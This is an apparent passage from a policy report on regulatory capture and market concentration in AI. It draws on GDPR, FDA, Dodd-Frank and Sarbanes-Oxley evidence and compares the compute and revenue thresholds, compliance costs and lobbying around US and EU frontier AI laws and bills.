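The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, so economists could compare the weeks before and after. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the law required app developers to ask for customers' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeting advertisements. Customers also gained the right to see, correct and erase their data.

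*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked which vendors supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with technology such as advertising tools. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. The rise came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and from the larger relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

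A large vendor can lose customers and still gain market share. For example, a large vendor might serve 60 websites while its small rivals serve 40 between them. If the large vendor loses 6 and the small ones lose 9, total use falls by 15 percent, as it did after the GDPR, but the large vendor's share rises from 60 percent to about 64 percent.

The researchers found that requests for visitors' consent did not account for the rise in concentration. A plausible explanation is that websites worried about their own legal liability and dropped the suppliers they knew least about. If so, lower compliance costs would have helped small suppliers only a little, because their customers would still have feared liability. The same could happen with AI if banks and hospitals respond to a new law by dealing only with the best-known developers.

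By the end of 2018, the changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, except among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most closely. This exception matters for AI because a regulator would watch frontier developers very closely. However, Johnson and colleagues counted the websites that used each vendor and didn't measure how much money the vendors made.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million smartphone apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps halved in the quarters after the law took effect. Their economic model, which compared the long-run market with and without the law, implied that users lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps beyond what they paid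 for them.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of those apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that all apps would soon need to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then carried out the first large removal of apps in the store's ten-year history. On a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect, the number of apps fell by 116,654. Apple's store, whose apps were subject to the same law, had no comparable drop. Its number of apps fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million between the second and third quarters of 2018, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016.

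This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps. The comparison with Apple is imperfect because Apple had always removed outdated apps, so its store probably had fewer neglected apps that a new law might cause developers to withdraw. The Oxford researchers also accept that the law may have made some apps unviable. They suggest that Google's stricter reviews and changes to its search results could explain much of the fall in new apps, but they don't estimate the share.

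Both sides also counted apps, many of which were copies of more popular ones. Losing a copy with added advertising trackers does little harm to competition. Even if the GDPR caused all the losses, the figures wouldn't show that large developers gained at the expense of small ones.

### Medicines, banks and company accounts

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large, established firms can bear the cost of proving this far better than small innovators. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) cites a 1990 study by Thomas, which found that FDA rules had large negative effects on small drug companies.

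Such a finding can't show whether the rules kept out medicines that didn't work or good ones whose makers couldn't afford the trials. Many small drug companies deal with the cost by taking a medicine through early trials and then selling it, or the whole company, to a large firm that can pay for the later ones. New ideas still reach patients, but large firms own them. A costly licence could have a similar effect in AI, with start-ups inventing new methods and then selling themselves to companies that already have approval.

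Peltzman makes the same point about the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules in 2010. He thinks its high fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Those costs very likely contributed, but the number of small American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the Act can't have caused the whole decline.

Exempting small companies from a rule can give them a reason to stay small. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires companies listed on the stock market to pay an outside auditor to examine their financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found in 2009 that some companies had stayed below $75 million by investing less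 and paying out more cash to shareholders.

This is what we would expect from the $500 million illustration. Staying below a compute threshold might be even easier, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance and can keep it just under the limit. That would do little damage to competition, but it could leave many models just below the threshold that no regulator has checked.

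### Costs across the whole economy

Studies of one law at a time may give a misleading picture if researchers mostly choose laws that look harmful. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic instead tried to measure what American companies of every size spend on compliance. They did it as follows:

1. They took official descriptions of 19,636 work tasks and judged how closely each was related to regulation.
2. They combined these into a score for each occupation. About a third of occupations involved some regulatory work, including nurse practitioners as well as compliance officers.
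3. They applied the scores to a government survey of staff and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, which gave the share of each company's wages that went on compliance.

The average company spent between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly the researchers defined it. The share was highest at companies with about 500 employees, where it was about 47 percent higher than at the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The share was therefore about a quarter higher at the largest companies than at the smallest, which is the opposite of what people usually assume.

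Trebbi and colleagues tested three explanations and found support for two. The share rises with size at first because many rules exempt small companies. It then falls because large companies can assign compliance to specialists, which spreads the fixed cost over more staff. They found no sign that uneven enforcement played a role. A company with this advantage may still spend heavily on compliance. The head of JPMorgan Chase told shareholders in 2014 that the bank would have added 13,000 compliance and control staff within three years.

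These results match the illustration quite well, since an exemption protects the smallest companies and leaves the heaviest burden on mid-sized ones. They are less useful for judging the effects of a licence. The researchers left out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and the profits that companies lose when a rule delays or stops an investment. They could also survey only existing companies, so they missed entrepreneurs who looked at the rules and gave up, who are the people a licence is most likely to keep out.

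Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested whether federal regulation had caused a decline in new American businesses. New business locations fell from 13.7 percent of all business locations in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the recession that began in 2007, while federal regulation grew. They used a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule affects. They followed 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, comparing each industry with itself over time and allowing for changes that affected the whole economy in a given year.

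They found no statistically significant link between regulation and the rate of new businesses, even when they allowed up to two years for the rules to have an effect. The decline was as visible in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones. More regulation was associated with slightly more job creation at large companies.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok's estimate is consistent with a modest effect in either direction. Doubling regulation in an industry could have lowered its rate of new businesses by about one percentage point or raised it by almost two, compared with an average of 10.6 percent. They counted workplaces rather than companies, so a new branch of a supermarket chain counted as a new business. They argue that this makes little difference, because across the economy the rates for new workplaces and new companies move closely together. Other economists who used similar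 data found that more regulation was associated with fewer new firms, and that the link was stronger for small firms.

This result is hard to apply to AI, mainly because counting words treats all rules alike. A rule that companies "must" keep records for three years counts as much as one that they "must" get a licence before operating. Goldschlag and Tabarrok wanted to measure the net effect of all federal rules, and they accept that some might reduce the number of new businesses while others increase it. Their study is good evidence against the claim that regulation in general prevents start-ups, but it can't show whether a particular licence would.

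Theory and data therefore agree fairly well about which companies bear the burden of compliance. The cost falls relative to company size once a company is large enough to employ specialists, and exemptions for small companies shift the burden to mid-sized ones. Theory and data agree much less about whether higher costs reduce the number of competitors. The GDPR study of web vendors suggests that they can, at least for a few months, but evidence from the whole economy suggests that the effect is usually too small to notice or that other effects cancel it out.

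### From other industries to a licence for training

The GDPR's closest equivalents in AI are duties on companies that sell or use AI systems, such as keeping records or telling customers how a system works. It is not much like a licence to train a model, because it applied from a single date to products already on sale, and nobody had to wait for permission. It also affected a huge number of companies, many of them tiny.

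Drug approval is a closer comparison, because a regulator examines each product before anyone may sell it. Afina and Lewis suggested this model for AI. But a medicine can earn money for a decade or more under patent, so its maker can survive a delay that would ruin an AI company. Drug regulators also know fairly well what a successful trial looks like, whereas AI developers would have to prepare for tests whose standards might change halfway through. A small company would have more trouble than a large one finding out what officials wanted.

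A licence to train would apply earlier than drug approval, before there was a product to test. The closest equivalent in medicine is permission to begin trials on people. An American company may usually start these 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, so that a start-up would know the longest it would have to wait for an answer. But an overworked regulator might let a dangerous training run go ahead because nobody had read the application in time.

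The number of companies is also very different. Johnson and colleagues could observe thousands of websites choosing between vendors, whereas a licence for training runs on 100,000 chips might cover only a handful of developers. With so few, researchers can't predict statistically whether one more company would have joined them. Yet a single company matters a lot in a market that small. If six developers with equal market shares became five, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would rise from 1,667 to 2,000. That 20 percent increase is larger than the rise in concentration among web vendors after the GDPR.

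## Who AI laws and bills cover, and what compliance costs

By December 2026, no American law required a company to get a licence before training or releasing an AI model. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier developers, the European Union had a broader law in force, and members of Congress had proposed much stricter laws. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

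The table runs from rules that require disclosure to an outright ban.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Firms it mainly affects | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A few leading labs | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 | The same as California's | The same labs | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
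| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | The most powerful models | The same labs | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | The same labs and others that sell in Europe | Test models, reduce risks and report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July and since revised | 10²⁶ operations, then two tiers by revenue and spending (July text) | The leading labs in the top tier | Accept audits and outside verification, and obey orders to halt a model |
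| MONITOR Act | Bill | Advanced models | The leading labs | Get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | The leading labs | Admit government evaluators, meet safety standards and accept liability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, introduced in September | Superintelligence and its listed "precursor" traits | Any developer | Stop |

### From disclosure to prohibition

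California's law requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. These laws are far less restrictive than nuclear licensing, because a company that discloses an alarming test result can still release the model.

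The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a model trained with more than that poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and protect it from theft. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can restrict or recall one afterwards.

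All three main federal proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Unless the Secretary intervened, companies could release models without government approval. The MONITOR Act would instead require approval before release, similar to a reactor licence.

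Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would go further still by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even in-house. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. They think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

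Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, let the government block releases, and allow those decisions to be challenged in court. The negotiators hadn't published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

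The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argues that it would criminalise AI that already exists. A ban is the hardest of these measures to describe as protecting large companies from competition, because it would stop the leaders first. Rivals could then catch up to the legal limit, unless the pause applied to them too.

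The US government has already approved an AI model's release without a statute requiring approval. In summer 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, Axios reported on 8 July that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. The partners could use a powerful new model before their competitors. An informal system like this may also be worse for small companies than one with published rules, because they are less likely to know which official to call.

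### How thresholds spare small developers

A compute threshold exempts most developers because they can't afford to cross it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs at least $100 million, so a start-up with $1 million could buy no more than a hundredth of that compute.

Revenue thresholds then lighten the duties on smaller companies that do cross it. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, used revenue of $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft but has three tiers, which the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

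- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new or substantially changed model and report serious incidents.
- A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly independent audit. It has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
- A "very large" developer must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. Its revenue over the same period exceeds $5 billion and its AI spending is at least $10 billion.

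Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be in the top tier, while a university that trained a frontier model for $150 million would stay in the bottom tier.

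The spending test improves on a test of revenue alone. Under the June draft, a car maker that trained one frontier model would have had the same duties as OpenAI, because its car sales would have put its revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would cover the car maker only if it also spent $1 billion on AI.

But a developer has to meet both conditions to move up a tier. A company could raise $20 billion from investors, spend it all on training and stay in the bottom tier because it had nothing to sell. That helps entrants, but it makes little sense for safety, since a model can escape or attack someone before it earns any revenue.

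Another approach is to count users. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball has a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. This would exempt almost every start-up. It would also not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only in-house, and probably not copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, since the draft counts people who log in to the developer's system.

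### Growth, modification and dependence

A fast-growing company can pass California's revenue threshold months before the full duties apply, because the threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year. If a developer's revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027, it would be one of the largest AI companies in the world but have only the lighter duties throughout 2027. The full duties would apply from January 2028.

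The FRONTIER Act would instead require monthly checks of whether a developer qualifies as large. A developer that newly qualified would have 90 days to write a safety framework, put it into practice, publish it and hire an auditor. A company would know in advance that its spending was approaching $1 billion, and a sensible one would start preparing at half that amount. The deadline would be much harder to meet if the few qualified auditors were already working for the leading developers.

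**Fine-tuning.** A small company that modifies someone else's model could end up in the bottom tier by accident. The July text counts the computation used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up might download a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and spend $50,000 adapting it to legal work. If the original run counts towards the start-up's total, it has arguably trained a frontier model and must publish a report and watch for incidents, but if only its own computation counts, it is far below the threshold. Legislators could remove this doubt in one sentence, and they should, because thousands of companies adapt models this way.

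Some lawmakers have deliberately included such companies. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill that did not pass, counted anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered frontier model as one of its developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. At Sastry and colleagues' price, someone adapting a model of 10²⁶ operations could spend about $33 million on computation before crossing that threshold.

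**Open weights.** This leaves open-weight developers with the opposite worry, that they will have to answer for what other people do to their models. If someone removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it but falls below every threshold, regulators and victims will naturally try to hold the original developer responsible.

The July FRONTIER Act gives that developer only partial protection. It excludes harm a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not "materially contribute" to it. A model that helps design a virus after someone has removed its refusals has clearly contributed. The bill also treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so a developer that had already put the model online would have to publish a new report before letting people download it.

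Liability could burden open-weight developers more than any reporting duty would. If a closed model attacks someone, its developer can find the account, shut it off and fix the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, and may have earned nothing from them. A strict liability rule might therefore end open release of frontier models without banning it. People who agree with Hinton that open release is like selling bombs at RadioShack would welcome that, but it would also remove some of the large companies' cheapest competitors.

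The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different federal blueprint, calls liability the hardest part to define, because someone has to turn the principle into a workable standard. For open weights, that standard would have to specify how much misuse a developer should have foreseen.

**Building on a covered model.** Most AI start-ups pay to use another company's frontier model instead of training their own, so a rule can hurt them without mentioning them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can suspend a model for 45 days and a final one for 90, with renewals. A start-up whose product runs on that model would lose access while the order lasted, even though it had broken no rule. It could switch to another supplier, but it may have spent months tuning its software to the old model.

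Requiring approval before release can give an AI developer an advantage over customers who sell competing products. While a new model waits for approval, its developer may still use it in-house to write software or plan products, but customers have only the previous model. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this advantage by requiring tests before internal use as well. That provision is meant for safety, since an AI can do harm inside a laboratory, but it would also make competition fairer.

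### Estimates of the cost

Most estimates of the cost of AI rules cover paperwork, and they depend on what the estimator assumes a company already does. In 2021 a team led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated for the European Commission what the AI Act would cost companies with "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For a system assumed to cost €170,000 to develop, the team estimated compliance costs of about €29,000 a year, or 17 percent of the development cost. A company that also had to set up a quality-management system from scratch would pay another €193,000 to €330,000.

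The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, used these figures to calculate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small share of all AI, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. A company that already tests its software and keeps records would pay much less. The researchers are right about the total, but a new company building a high-risk system would still face the full 17 percent if it had none of this work in place.

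Compliance costs are small for frontier developers compared with what they already spend. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had several chatbots read an early version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how long compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the higher figure comes to $560,000, or about half a percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. This is weak evidence, because the estimates came from chatbots and legislators later rewrote the bill, but even if the cost were ten times higher, it would be about 6 percent of the cost of the training run.

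Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that growth continued. $560,000 is about 0.06 percent of $1 billion.

The €330,000 quality system costs a business with revenue of €10 million 3.3 percent of one year's sales, but the expense is negligible for a frontier developer. Rules on how companies use AI apply to thousands of small businesses, while disclosure rules for frontier models apply to a handful of rich ones. People who want to protect start-ups probably have more to fear from the rules on AI use, though rules on frontier models get most of the attention.

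Audits and verification would cost more than writing reports. If they brought the total to $10 million a year, the hypothetical fixed compliance cost used earlier, the three-year total would be 3 percent of the minimum spending for the FRONTIER Act's large tier and 0.3 percent of the minimum for its very large tier. That tenfold difference would give the leaders a real advantage, but a 3 percent cost would rarely persuade a company with $1 billion to give up.

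Delays in approval could do that far more easily. A developer at the bottom of the large tier spends about $28 million a month on AI. If it had to wait three months for approval while its staff and chips stood idle, the delay would cost up to $83 million, more than eight years of the assumed compliance costs. The delay would cost much less if the developer could start on its next model, but a start-up with one model and impatient investors may not be able to.

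Fines can also be hardest on small companies. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €50 million in revenue could be fined 30 percent of it. The July FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order, regardless of the company's size. Regulators would probably seek less than the maximum from a small company, but potential investors have to consider the worst case.

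Nobody can yet estimate the two largest possible costs with any confidence. One is liability, which depends on how courts would interpret a bill that Congress hasn't passed. The other is the cost of changing or withdrawing a model that fails a test, though the rule is meant to make companies do this if the test measures real danger.

### Why there are so few frontier developers

Regulation can't be the main reason for today's concentration, because the concentration came first. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs in June 2026, when California's law was less than six months old and New York's had not taken effect. Reuters, as summarised by Stan, named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. Even a market split equally among five labs would exceed the common warning level on the Herfindahl-Hirschman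 Index, a measure of market concentration.

Capital costs limit competition much more than compliance costs do. An H100 chip has sold for about $30,000, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion, excluding the building, electricity and staff. AI companies can rent chips instead, but the providers are few and large. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure market in late 2025, and all three also make AI models. Most of the chips come from one manufacturer.

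The cost of data is harder to measure. Much of the text that developers train on is free to anyone who can collect it, but they increasingly have to pay for the best remaining material. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which is 150 times the assumed yearly compliance cost of $10 million. That payment was for breaking copyright law, not for licensing the books, but it suggests that start-ups face legal risks beyond AI safety bills.

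Several developers outside the richest companies are close to the leaders, though, so capital alone doesn't determine who can compete. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million in chip time, not counting earlier research and failed attempts. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open-weight models are still only about six months behind the best closed ones. Newer American companies such as Thinking Machines and Reflection have also released models. Later developers can copy published methods and avoid the leaders' mistakes.

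There are two markets. Very few companies can build the best model in the world, and a compliance cost of $10 million hardly affects which companies can. Many more can build a model as good as the best from a year ago, and for DeepSeek, $10 million would have been almost twice the cost of its final training run. The FRONTIER Act would not have covered that run, because it used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

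Whether rules entrench the leading companies therefore depends heavily on where legislators set the threshold and how it changes. Gains in training efficiency are a reason to lower it over time, but the July FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise it. They must review it at least every two years and consider changes in efficiency, but they will need a new law from Congress to lower it if cheap models become dangerous. An earlier federal bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but required Congress to approve it.

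A threshold that regulators can raise but not lower suits smaller developers, because regulators cannot extend the law to cover them. But the same restriction gradually exempts more models as powerful as those that worried Congress. Legislators who want to protect both safety and competition would do better to let the threshold fall while keeping compliance cheap for small developers.

### Rules that leave room for entrants

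Tiered duties are the most common way to do this, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers are fairly well designed. Their main weakness is that a company must meet two conditions to leave the bottom tier, so a rich company without customers can stay there. Congress could fix this by making very high spending enough on its own to move a company up.

The test a rule uses can also favour the leading companies. Under the July text, outside verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a billion users has more expected benefits than an equally risky newcomer with a million, so the leader could pass more easily. Only very large developers face this test, which limits the harm to competition, but a fixed limit on risk would be fairer.

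The SAFE AI Act raises a similar problem because it would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the inputs it uses to develop them. If CAISI let every company double its chips each year, a leader with 100,000 could go to 200,000, while an entrant with 10,000 could only go to 20,000, and the gap would grow from 90,000 to 180,000. A common ceiling of 200,000 chips would slow the leader just as much but let the entrant catch up.

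The private verifiers that test AI systems have only a few possible customers, and losing one could ruin them. The July FRONTIER Act is meant to protect their independence by licensing them and having the Government Accountability Office report on the market every year. It also bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. Competition might lower prices, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient.

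The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are so few labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. It would probably be better for entrants too, because taxpayers could pay for the tests and a start-up wouldn't have to outbid Google for a verifier's time. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so developers may soon be bidding against each other for them.

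**Time limits.** A government tester without enough staff will delay models or approve them without proper testing. The institute warns that a rule against releasing untested models would work only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. A deadline forces officials to decide, but somebody still has to choose whether missing it means automatic approval, which protects entrants, or automatic refusal, which protects the public.

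Congress could treat closed and open-weight models differently. A developer can take a closed model offline in minutes if it turns out to be dangerous, so automatic approval is a tolerable risk, especially if the government can issue an emergency order afterwards. Under the July FRONTIER Act, such orders expire unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so the stronger case there is for making the developer wait for approval.

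**Public computing.** Governments could also lower the larger barrier by giving newcomers access to chips. California's SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Such clusters are useful to academics and people who test models, but few would be large enough to train a frontier model. The European Commission's April 2025 plan for up to five "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each, is closer to the size needed. But it would cost billions of euros, and officials would have to decide which companies got the chips.

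Replacing the three state frontier laws with one set of federal rules would mainly save large companies money, though supporters of federal legislation often argue that separate state laws hurt small companies most. The state laws are aimed at the most powerful models, so most small developers have nothing to comply with in any state. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could have included all three frontier laws. By December all three main proposals left stronger state laws in place, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

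The July FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the antitrust review that Congress once required for nuclear licences. Reviewing each AI model would be too slow, because a model might be obsolete before its review was finished. It would make more sense for competition authorities to review the rules themselves every year or two, checking how many developers had entered the market, how long each had waited for approval and how much they had paid. If newcomers waited twice as long as Google, for example, officials would know to fix the approval process.

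## What large AI companies have asked governments for

The frontier AI laws passed so far place little burden on small developers, but large companies may still have shaped them. The main evidence for or against this is what those companies asked for, in public and in private.

### The accusers and their interests

In October 2023 LeCun, then at Meta, wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were doing "massive corporate lobbying" to capture AI regulation. On the Cannes panel a few months later, according to Wodecki, he compared tighter AI rules to an Ottoman ban on the printing press. He thought such rules were a means of control that also protected corporations with a vested interest.

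Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team, made a similar charge in the *Australian Financial Review* that October, saying that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The investor Marc Andreessen had already cast AI executives as Yandle's bootleggers in June 2023, warning of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

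In September 2026, two days after Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, Bolt (2026) made the same charge in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*.

Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. When LeCun made the charge, Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, which strict licensing rules might have stopped. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, so they could gain customers if free models became illegal or more expensive to release. These interests are a reason to check what each side says, but since both sides have them, they don't show who is right.

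### What the accusation predicts

If the leading AI companies want regulation to protect them from competition, as their accusers say, we would expect them to ask for licences that are expensive to get and that cover the developers most likely to catch up with them. We would expect them to oppose exemptions for those developers. We would also expect them to keep supporting strict rules when a legislature is close to passing them, since a licensing requirement can't protect them until it becomes law.

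A company that mainly wants to avoid regulation would instead prefer voluntary commitments, or a weak national law that replaces stronger state laws.

Support for strict rules is weak evidence of a company's motives, because the company might sincerely fear AI or might want to keep competitors out. Opposition is more informative, because a company that wants licensing to protect it from competitors has little reason to oppose it. Large technology companies can also use the state more easily through existing regulation. Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they have often done this instead of seeking new rules to keep competitors out.

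### OpenAI and the licence it proposed

The best evidence for the accusation that large AI companies want regulation to protect them from competition is from May 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to issue and revoke licences for AI development above a certain scale of capabilities. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Nine days later Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest investor and owns many data centres, published a blueprint that supported licensing both highly capable models and the data centres that run them.

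But Altman also told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back small companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. The licence he proposed would have applied to OpenAI first. Such an exemption protects a start-up only while it is behind, so the licence could still have hampered a company about to catch up, or Meta if it wanted to release a frontier model openly. The testimony therefore fits the accusation fairly well, although the exemptions would make the licence a less useful barrier than the accusers suggest.

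OpenAI was less supportive of strict rules when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. *TIME* reported in June 2023, based on documents it obtained from the European Commission, that the company had lobbied to weaken the act. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was "not a high-risk system" by itself. High-risk status would have brought much heavier duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI had wanted this, but other companies had asked for it too.

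Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". So OpenAI proposed a licence when none was close to becoming law, and two years later, when its market position was worth far more, it opposed a very similar requirement.

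### California's two bills

The companies' responses to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, are good evidence of their positions because the bill came close to becoming law. It would have required developers to follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm did too, which put them on the same side as most of the companies they had accused of using regulation to limit competition. Elon Musk was the main supporter among the heads of large developers.

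Anthropic asked legislators to amend SB 1047 by dropping a planned state agency and relying mostly on penalties after a disaster instead of enforcement beforehand. The bill's sponsor accepted several of its requests, and Anthropic then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This meets part of the test for capture, because a company asked for changes and got several of them. But the changes made the bill less strict for every covered developer, including Anthropic's rivals.

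Amodei gave his own account in a post on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He writes that Anthropic expected the bill to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that all of them detested it. He spent hours a day for several weeks working on the bill, drafting alternative versions and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict.

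Amodei also read academic work on regulatory capture to see whether the charge had merit. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes almost no sense. He is not a neutral judge of this, but the public record of other companies' opposition to SB 1047 supports his account of it.

The bill spared start-ups by covering only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in part that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

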